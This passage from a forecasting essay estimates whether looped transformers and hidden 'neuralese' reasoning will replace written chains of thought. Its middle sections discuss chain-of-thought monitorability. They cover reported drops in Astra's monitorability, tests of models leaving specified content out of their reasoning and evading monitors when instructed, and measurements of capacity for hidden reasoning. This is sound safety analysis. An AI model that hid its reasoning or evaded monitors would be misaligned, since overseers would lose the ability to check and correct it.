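Raschka observes that Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy. This is weak evidence that Astra's reasoning has moved out of the text, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write down. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people would conclude from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden.

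## Why latent reasoning may spread faster or slower than past architectures

Using the base rate assumes that latent reasoning is a typical hard-to-train design, which it may not be. In 2025 Arike collected 13 arguments about whether language models will move to neuralese, six for and seven against, and reached no confident view. Several concern only long hidden chains and have little bearing on running a few layers twice. The base rate already reflects others. For instance, Arike counts decades of trouble with recurrent networks as evidence against a switch. But every design in the class of 16 was hard to train, so lowering the estimate for that reason would count the same difficulty twice.

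### Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training

Losing parallel training matters much less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Any model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, and it often waits for a program to run or a web page to load, so passing a vector along with each token adds little delay.

Developers are also putting more computation into this stage. Arike estimates that they used to put about 100 times as much into pretraining as into everything after it, while xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were about equal.

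How much this helps depends on how expensive the new design makes pretraining. If pretraining takes a share *q* of the computation and the design multiplies its cost by *k*, the total cost changes by a factor of

*q* × *k* + (1 − *q*),

assuming reinforcement learning costs the same as before. For the full-bandwidth transformer, *k* is about 1.28. With a 100-to-1 split, the developer pays 28 percent more in total, and with an even split 14 percent more. But if a design had to pretrain one token at a time and this cost 1,000 times as much, an even split would still leave the whole run about 500 times as expensive. So the growth of reinforcement learning favors cheap approximations to vector feedback, and does almost nothing for fully sequential pretraining.

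Converting finished models, as with the looped Qwen3 models and the hybrid agents, would speed adoption because developers don't have to risk a full pretraining run on the new design. But conversion may give worse results, as Nanbeige's developers found.

Greater capability in principle is weak evidence that an architecture will be adopted. Arike also lists the argument that a model with hidden recurrence can do everything a chain of thought allows and can compute internally for as long as it needs. That is true, but neural Turing machines also extended what a network could do in principle, and they failed because training them was slow and unreliable.

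### AI agents and a handful of developers

AI systems now do part of the research, which they did not do when earlier architectures took over. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents working without help in October completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

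The details are less encouraging for a new architecture. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Mixture of experts was delayed partly by serving software. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale a system up. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

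Agents can improve the standard design too. FlashAttention removed much of the reason to switch to linear attention, and an agent might find a similar fix. Automated research should therefore speed up the adoption of whichever designs win, but it's much less clear that it makes latent reasoning more likely to win.

The small number of leading developers could also speed adoption, since three or four companies switching might be enough for a majority. In 2012 a whole research field had to change its habits, although it did so within about two years. But with so few developers, one company's refusal to switch would also slow adoption considerably. Copying may be harder this time as well, because earlier architectures spread through recipes that anyone could use, and OpenAI hasn't published Astra's. GLM-5.4's layer plan is public, however, and that may turn out to matter more.

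### Written reasoning as training data

Human writing and the text that developers generate with older models both contain a huge amount of step-by-step reasoning, but there is no comparable collection of continuous thoughts. Arike credits James Chua with the argument that this makes natural language a "sweet spot" that training will tend to stay near, even if something better exists further away.

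A useful model also has to produce emails, essays and code. If its internal concepts are far from human language, it has to translate them. If they are close, it gains less by reasoning without words. The hybrid agents fit the second case, since ordinary tokens could replace their continuous thoughts with little loss.

This is a good reason to expect written reasoning to survive, but not to doubt looped transformers, since they learn from the same text and write the same kind of answers. Comparisons with people are also inconclusive. Some people report having no inner monologue, while others find it hard to think without words. Arike cites a study that found no link between impaired inner speech and certain general mental abilities, but the study had only 11 patients.

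### Depth takes time

Extra layers also make each batch take longer to process. Arike notes that training runs rarely last longer than six months, because by then better chips and methods are available. At 10 seconds per batch, a six-month run can process about 1.6 million batches. If doubling the depth doubles the time per batch, that falls to 0.8 million. A developer can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra examples help very little.

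But looping doesn't have to add much depth. Loopie is only about an eighth deeper than the design it started from, while GLM-5.4's loop adds 36 percent. If the time per token rises in proportion, GLM-5.4 has to write 26 percent fewer tokens to finish an answer as quickly as it would without the loop, and it isn't known whether it does. The hybrid agents saved more steps than that, but they used continuous thoughts, which add no layers.

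Latency is therefore a reason to stop at two or three passes. It is a weaker objection to continuous thoughts, because each hidden step takes about as long as generating a token.

### Who wants readable reasoning

Readable reasoning is useful even to people who don't worry about AI safety. Developers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and customers use it to fix their prompts. One user described switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its visible reasoning made good prompts easier to write, even though they didn't think the model was smarter. Researchers can also see where a model's reasoning goes wrong and design training to correct it, which Arike considers one of the stronger reasons to expect no switch to latent reasoning.

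Developers' own use of the chain of thought is a stronger reason to expect slow adoption than customers' interest in it, since a company can hide the full text from customers or show them only a summary. This reason applies to a model that moves most of its reasoning into vectors, but not to one with a small loop, which still writes a long chain that developers can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that people can check a model's written reasoning for an intent to misbehave, that this opportunity may be fragile, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper had around forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them alongside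 capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Pachocki was one of the authors, but signing a position paper doesn't commit a researcher's employer to anything.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, turned similar ideas into recommended industry norms in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The forum wants developers to publish monitorability tests and, all else equal, to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". A company could do both and still move its models' reasoning into vectors.

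OpenAI has gone further in writing. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, who work there, describe an ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. They also promised that each future OpenAI system card will report how monitorable a model's reasoning is and how well the model can control what it writes there. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the company's test data so that others can run the same checks. These promises restrict how OpenAI trains the text and oblige it to publish measurements, but they don't limit how much computation can happen between tokens.

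The closest thing to an external obligation is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed in full. According to TNW, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and outside evaluators' findings, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A developer can provide all of this for a model with no written reasoning.

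Public commitments of this kind therefore slow latent reasoning mainly by making a loss of readability visible, so their effect depends on whether anyone acts on the measurements.

### How much the text still reveals

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI released the model anyway. However, it also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to try.

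More than one company has this problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Google DeepMind also rates its Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than earlier versions.

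The institute found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

Another way to judge what the text is worth is to measure what models can do without it. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a project of Redwood Research and other groups, gave 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning first. For each question they measured or estimated how long a person would need. They then fitted a curve equivalent to

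chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *b* is how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and *h* is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 3 minutes and *b* = 1, for example, the model would solve 20 percent of 12-minute tasks.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. Ward and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on hidden reasoning, since forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may hurt its performance. They measured models' capacity for hidden reasoning and don't claim that models hide their reasoning in practice.

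The test suite soon proved too easy for Astra. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, researchers ran the model on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. The fitted curve became almost flat, crossing 80 percent success for tasks of one minute and 50 percent for tasks of two and a half hours. To get a more sensible figure, they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

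| Model | Tasks without written reasoning | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Short-answer benchmarks | 3 minutes | 0.8 to 62 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, without saturated benchmarks | 9 minutes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
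| GPT-6 Astra | AI Security Institute math test, in the system card | 31 minutes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | AI Security Institute math test, December report | about 40 minutes | – |

The researchers' best guess for Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that this assumes Astra would fail every new task lasting two to four hours, when it might succeed on perhaps half. The commenter preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which is a safer claim. Even 8 minutes is more than the earlier trend implied for 2028. No single number describes Astra well, though, because its horizon ranged from about 15 seconds on one type of number puzzle to over two hours on a test of spotting sabotage.

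When the same researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition math problems, Astra's accuracy rose from 77 percent to about 89 percent. The numbers contained no reasoning for a reader to follow, but they evidently helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel.

All this makes the loss of readability a weaker obstacle to latent reasoning, since a developer gives up less by hiding reasoning that was already hard to monitor. Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying that reliance on monitoring the chain of thought is gradually diminishing. A company that relies less on the text has less reason to keep it.

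But models still depend heavily on text for long tasks. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with earlier work in which the horizon for software tasks, with written reasoning allowed, doubled every 182 days. If the two trends are comparable, the ratio of models' horizon with writing to their horizon without it doubled about once a year up to GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, and Astra may have reversed the growth in this ratio. Still, it suggests that text's usefulness to the models may hold back a full switch to latent reasoning more than the promises do.

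Concern about readability has done little to slow the adoption of looped transformers with a few passes. OpenAI reportedly adopted a loop but limited it to keep the reasoning readable, so the concern may have affected the number of passes more than the decision to loop.

### Will developers take the risk while scaling works?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that leading labs won't bet on new paradigms as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If they stopped improving, he expects the labs would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then continue from the same point. Alexander is answering people who think human-level AI must be distant because it needs a new paradigm, but his argument applies equally well to latent reasoning.

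The slow start of mixture of experts partly supports it, but developers did eventually switch without waiting for dense models to stop improving.

The main objection to Alexander's argument is that looping modifies the transformer rather than replacing it. The blocks, the training text and the written answers stay the same, and a developer who dislikes the result can go back to separate layers in the next model. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a delay for shallow loops. It gives more reason to expect one for replacing the chain of thought, which Alexander dates to 2024 and lists as a landmark alongside deep learning and the transformer.

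Alexander also estimates when the next paradigm might arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. In its simplest form, if the last big advance came *T* years ago, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for another is

*T* / (*T* + *s*).

Transformers are nine years old, so there is an even chance of another advance of that size within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. The same rule applied to written reasoning, which has been a landmark for only two years, gives an even chance of a comparable advance within two years and a 25 percent chance within eight months. The estimate depends almost entirely on which advance one counts from, and in either case the next advance may not be latent reasoning.

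A quick switch after a slowdown is more plausible for some designs than for others. Loops already run in released models, so developers could add passes within months. Continuous thoughts would probably take longer, because developers would still have to solve the remaining training problems.

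## The forecast

Looped transformers with a few passes will probably be standard by the end of 2031. Very long hidden chains probably won't be, and latent reasoning is unlikely to fully replace the written chain of thought.

| Outcome | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformers with a few passes are standard | 25% (10–30) | 50% (25–60) | 60% (25–70) |
| Most new leading models use very long hidden chains | 4% (1–13) | 10% (4–33) | 15% (6–33) |
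| Latent reasoning has replaced the written chain of thought | 1% (0–7) | 3% (1–16) | 5% (1–16) |

Each figure is the chance that the adoption date falls by the end of that year. Since the adoption date is the start of a majority that lasts a year, nobody could confirm an adoption date at the end of 2027 until the end of 2028. The ranges show the chances under other defensible assumptions and aren't confidence intervals. For hidden chains, the table uses Arike's limit of 10,000 serial operations.

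### Loops with a few passes

The best precedents for a shallow loop are mixture of experts and the five easy changes to the transformer, because developers could add each of them and keep the rest of the design. The most natural date to count from is late 2025, when Ouro showed that a loop could work over trillions of training tokens. If we count from the Universal Transformer in 2018, looping is already older than any of the six changes was when it became standard.

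Looping is therefore a little over a year old. Grouped-query attention and rotary encoding were standard by that age. The other four changes took 24, 36, 40 and 48 months, though mixture of experts took 96 if counted from 2017. Counting from Ouro, looping will be about 26 months old at the end of 2027, and one of those four changes was standard by that age. At the end of 2029 it will be about 50 months old, and at least three of the four were standard by then. So if looping eventually succeeds, the chance that it does so by the end of 2027 is about 25 percent, and by the end of 2029 about 75 percent. The 90 percent figure for 2031 is a guess that leaves room for another change as slow as mixture of experts.

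All six changes succeeded, so they don't show how often such changes fail. Google's 2021 test of 51 transformer variants allows a rough estimate. Five ideas produced clear gains, and three of them became standard. By the Beta calculation used earlier, that puts the chance of an idea with clear gains becoming standard at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. The looped model in the test, the Universal Transformer, did badly, so looping counts as an idea with clear gains only because of newer results such as those in *SMELT*.

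Looping has also missed the early period in which two of the six changes took over. That lowers its chance of ever becoming standard:

(0.57 × 4/6) / (0.57 × 4/6 + 0.43) = 0.47.

Multiplying 47 percent by the three timing figures gives a base rate of 12, 35 and 42 percent.

The next step is to update on the six signals:

| Signal | Looped transformers | Continuous thoughts and vector feedback |
|---|---|---|
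| Lead at equal computation | Yes, on small budgets | Not tested |
| Reproduced recipe | Yes | No |
| Parallel training | Yes | Approximate |
| Library support | Yes | Partial |
| Use in a leading model | GLM-5.4, and reportedly Astra | None known |
| Removes a bottleneck | Partly | Yes |

The evidence that looped models lead at equal computation comes mainly from *SMELT*, with some support from Mixture-of-Recursions. Raschka notes that in the Mixture-of-Recursions comparison, the ordinary transformer won at the smallest size, but the looped design caught up in larger models and often did better. The bottleneck score is only partial because looping adds depth but doesn't help a model store more facts. Raschka describes experiments from June 2025 in which reusing blocks improved multi-step math but left how much the model memorized nearly unchanged.

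Most of these signals shouldn't raise the estimate further, because the 57 percent already assumes a clear gain in a controlled test, and nearly every small change to the transformer is easy to copy and runs well on existing chips. The remaining signal is use in a leading model. None of the 16 hard-to-train designs had this signal in time, so it has no measured likelihood ratio. Some designs became standard after such releases and others didn't, so a ratio of 2 seems fair. That raises the odds of eventual success from 0.89 to 1.78, and the probability from 47 to 64 percent.

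The last adjustment raises the timing figures to 40 percent for 2027 and 80 percent for 2029, because looping may be about to spread as quickly as earlier changes did. In the 53-model dataset, RMSNorm, gated units and mixture of experts each went from one or two models in one year to a majority the next. Developers can evidently move quickly on looping too. On September 10, Yicai's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026) carried a broker's note reporting that the Chinese company Zhipu had made effective depth a priority and finished its first experiments. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which uses a loop, in November.

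| Step | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12% | 35% | 42% |
| After the leading-model signal | 16% | 48% | 58% |
| After the change in timing | 26% | 51% | 58% |

The estimated chance of eventual success remains 64 percent. *SMELT*'s saving might disappear in full-size training runs, which is a reason to lower the estimate. But only a few developers need to switch, and any of them can return to separate layers in their next model.

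The change in timing has the largest effect on the 2027 estimate, and the weight given to leading models has the largest effect on the 2031 estimate, which is 42 percent with a ratio of 1 and 70 percent with a ratio of 4. The choice of precedents matters nearly as much. Treating looping as a one-year-old member of the hard-to-train class lowers its base rate for 2031 from 42 to 27 percent.

### Very long hidden chains

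Latent reasoning is best compared with the hard-to-train architectures. Under the looser rule for designs that haven't become standard, Coconut's December 2024 result on ProsQA counts as a first competitive result, so latent reasoning is two years old. Assuming a constant rate of adoption, a proposal of that age has an estimated 2 percent chance of becoming standard within one year, 6 percent within three and 9 percent within five.

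The signals are unfavorable. Nobody has independently reproduced a full-scale training recipe, and the lack of a reproduced recipe had a likelihood ratio of 0.36. But that ratio describes designs in their first two years, and mixture of experts, the only late success, also lacked a recipe at that stage. A reasonable compromise is a ratio of 0.6, the midpoint on a multiplicative scale between 0.36 and 1, which would mean no update. The missing test at equal computation gets no weight because its result could be favorable or unfavorable.

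Most of the reasons for departing from the base rate favor a higher forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. If adoption speeds up in proportion, its yearly rate rises by the same factor. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of training, and developers can add vector feedback to a finished model. Two reasons favor a lower forecast. Written reasoning remains useful to developers, and there is no stock of continuous thoughts to train on. Multiplying the odds by 3 is a judgment, and any factor from 1 to 6 would be defensible.

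For the end of 2031, the calculation is

0.09/0.91 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.178, and 0.178/1.178 = 15 percent.

| Step | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| After the signals | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| After the reasons for departure | 4% | 10% | 15% |

The start date has the largest effect on the 2029 figure. The hybrid agents beat text-only methods on GAIA in 2026, which could reasonably count as the first competitive result. Continuous thoughts would then be a new proposal, with a base rate of 12.5 percent for 2027 and 31 percent for 2029 and 2031. Applying the full ratio of 0.36 and the same factor of 3 gives 13, 33 and 33 percent. For 2031, the factor of 3 matters about as much as the start date, since varying it from 1 to 6 moves the forecast from 6 to 26 percent.

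A much faster pace of research would also change the estimate. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Suppose most leading models have a 30 percent chance of using long hidden chains by the end of 2029 if that happens, and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Erdil's figure then gives 10 percent overall, and a figure of 50 percent gives 17.5. (In such a world, a count of new models over a full year might not mean much.)

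Roger's limit of 100,000 operations would lower these figures only a little, perhaps to 12 percent for 2031. A deep model that fed back a vector with every token would exceed both limits early in a long answer. The choice of limit matters mainly for models that use latent reasoning in short bursts.

### Replacing the written chain of thought

A model like the full-bandwidth transformer can have a long hidden chain and still write out its reasoning, so long hidden chains should be much more likely than the replacement of written reasoning.

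Some evidence suggests that feedback reduces how much models write. Raschka reports that it shortened the full-bandwidth base model's reasoning on MATH500 without hurting accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. Models still need text for long tasks, and companies have promised to keep measuring how readable that text is.

If long hidden chains become standard, there seems to be about a one-in-three chance that they also replace the text. That gives probabilities of replacement of 1, 3 and 5 percent. Replacement without long chains would require models to keep returning to text after short hidden bursts, and this possibility adds less than a percentage point. The range in the opening table uses chances from one fifth to one half in place of one third, but the uncertainty about long hidden chains affects the result more than this choice does.

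### The prediction in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of neuralese is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In its March 2027 chapter, thousands of automated researchers help the fictional company OpenBrain give its AI "neuralese recurrence and memory".

The explanation alongside the story is more cautious. It says leading models in 2025 didn't use neuralese because the gains were small and parallel training would be lost. It forecasts that the balance of costs and benefits will look much better by April 2027, because techniques will have improved and more of the training will happen after pretraining. It also describes other routes to unreadable reasoning, such as artificial languages or written reasoning trained to look innocent. It says the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make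 the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which the forecasters later revised to about 75 percent. If neuralese slipped in proportion, the scenario's date for it would move from March 2027 to November 2027 at the 75 percent pace, or to March 2028 at the 65 percent pace.

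Their forecasts for automation then moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They estimated that the current speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

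These revisions don't simply apply to neuralese. A five-month lead would have put neuralese in October 2026, but the closest thing to it by then was Astra's reported loop, which is far too shallow to match the scenario.

### Prediction markets

Several prediction markets cover latent reasoning, with quite different definitions.

The Manifold questions *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* and *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* use the same criterion. A model qualifies if some internal activation can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token or some other discrete state. SOTA models are roughly the best three to five, and they must be in real use.

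Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space...?* has a much weaker test. It only requires the best reasoning model to produce a vector and process it again with the same weights at least once before writing more text. The market's creator has said recurrent blocks count.

Manifold's question *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"...?* depends mainly on whether people can follow the model's thinking, whatever its architecture. A mixture of text, images and video would probably count.

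Roger's Manifold question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, has no fixed date because it concerns the first AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold. Roger's post introducing it, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, compares the limit to human thought. If a neuron takes a millisecond to fire, a brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. On the same scale, Arike's limit corresponds to ten seconds of thought.

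Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) is about the first public release, and the model doesn't have to be a leading one.

| Question | Date of price | Participants | By January 2027 | By January 2028 | Later or undated | If Astra is looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading models use neuralese | October 30, 2025 | 1 | 34% | 59% | 83% by January 2030 | No, unless the other leading models also qualify |
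| At least one does | October 31, 2025 | 3 | 28% | 52% | 83% by January 2030 | Probably no if the number of passes is capped |
| At least one does | December 14, 2025 | 7 | 38% | 54% | 87% by January 2030 | As above |
| Best model reasons in latent space | April 19, 2026 | 16 | 39% | 57% | 65% by January 2029 | Yes, if Astra counts as the best model |
| A leading model thinks in neuralese | February 2026 | 22 | – | – | 70% by end of 2030 | No, while people can follow its reasoning |
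| Early transformative AI primarily uses text | December 18, 2025 | 10 | – | – | 47% | No direct effect |
| First public neuralese model | August 2025 | 13 | – | – | Median June 19, 2027 | Depends on whether a shallow loop counts |

All these prices predate Astra's release. The first two rows are also inconsistent. The probability that all leading models use neuralese can't be higher than the probability that at least one does, but the prices, taken a day apart, were 34 and 28 percent. One market had one trader and the other had three, so nobody had much reason to correct the difference.

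### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

A loop in Astra would settle one of these questions but barely affect some of the others. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that Astra is looped and, if it is, a 70 percent chance that the creator of the market on the best model treats Astra as the leader and accepts the evidence. That market then has about a 60 percent chance of resolving yes by January 2027, up from 39 percent in April. The chance that most leading models will use long hidden chains a year later is still only 4 percent.

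The neuralese markets are harder to resolve because their general definition conflicts with one of their examples. The definition requires that an activation can circulate an arbitrary number of times, which a fixed loop of two or three passes doesn't allow. But one of the listed examples that would count is a model that writes tokens and also feeds continuous activations back into earlier layers, which, read literally, describes any looped transformer. The general definition should probably take priority. Astra would then count only if its number of passes has no fixed limit or if hidden results can keep passing from token to token, as in Baert's memory-sharing example. Hashim also concludes that a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth would hardly count as neuralese.

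Definitions explain less of the gap for later dates. A reasonable estimate is a 25 percent chance that at least one leading model will have a long hidden chain by the end of 2029, and a 10 percent chance that most will. In December 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of at least one by January 2030 at 87 percent. A model that feeds vectors back throughout a long answer would pass both that market's test and Arike's, so most of this 62-point gap reflects a real disagreement.

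The market price is a reason to take the upper end of the range seriously. It isn't a strong reason to abandon the base rate, because seven traders set it by betting play money before anyone knew about Astra.

The other two high figures are less comparable. The 70 percent for 2030 includes unreadable reasoning without latent vectors, such as a private shorthand. In Roger's market, a price of 47 percent for text implies 53 percent against it. But that market is about the time when AI speeds up progress thirtyfold, and by then automated researchers may have tried far more architectures than people have. An AI that answered in fewer than a million operations would also count against text.

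### Can 16 cases support a probability?

Sixteen cases, picked after their outcomes were known, can't support a precise probability. The estimate for hidden chains leans on a single late success, mixture of experts. Without that case, the remaining designs spent 45 years waiting beyond year two, with no adoptions. That doesn't make a late takeover impossible. If we count half an adoption to avoid a rate of zero, the five-year chance is

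1 − exp(−5 × 0.5/45) = 5 percent,

compared with 9 percent in the main calculation. The difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

The cases are more useful for showing how much evidence a bold forecast needs. Going from 9 percent to 50 percent requires multiplying the odds by about 10, but the signals and the reasons for departure together multiply them by only 1.8. Anyone who thinks most leading models will use long hidden chains by 2031 therefore needs evidence more than five times as strong, or an argument that the reference class is wrong.

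A forecaster who set the cases aside would have the same problem, because they would still rely on remembered examples, and people remember AlexNet and the transformer much more easily than neural Turing machines.

### Should detailed knowledge count for more?

A specialist might object that the future of latent reasoning depends on gradients, chips and training budgets, not on what happened to capsule networks. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula weights the specialist's view by how well such views correlate with actual outcomes. Suppose the specialist puts the chance of hidden chains by 2031 at 50 percent and the class average is 9 percent. If the correlation is 0.15, the corrected estimate is 15 percent, the same as the forecast here. If it is 0.5, the estimate is about 30 percent, close to the top of the range.

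Nobody has measured that correlation for architectures, but specialists' forecasts in nearby areas have been unstable. A chart by the forecasting company FutureSearch shows that three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had detailed knowledge throughout, moved their dates for a superhuman coder later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026.

Extrapolating from the past can fail just as badly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a best guess that Astra can already do about as much without written reasoning as Ward and colleagues' trend implied for the end of the decade. A forecast based on older architectures could also prove too slow, which is why the ranges for hidden chains are so wide.

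Detailed knowledge deserves the most weight when it concerns something developers have already done. Astra's reported loop and GLM-5.4's public one are the main reasons the 2027 estimate for shallow loops is more than twice its base rate. If a leading developer trained a model with vector feedback at full scale, including reinforcement learning, and chose to release it, that would be comparable evidence for long hidden chains, and a base rate of 2 percent a year would be much too low.
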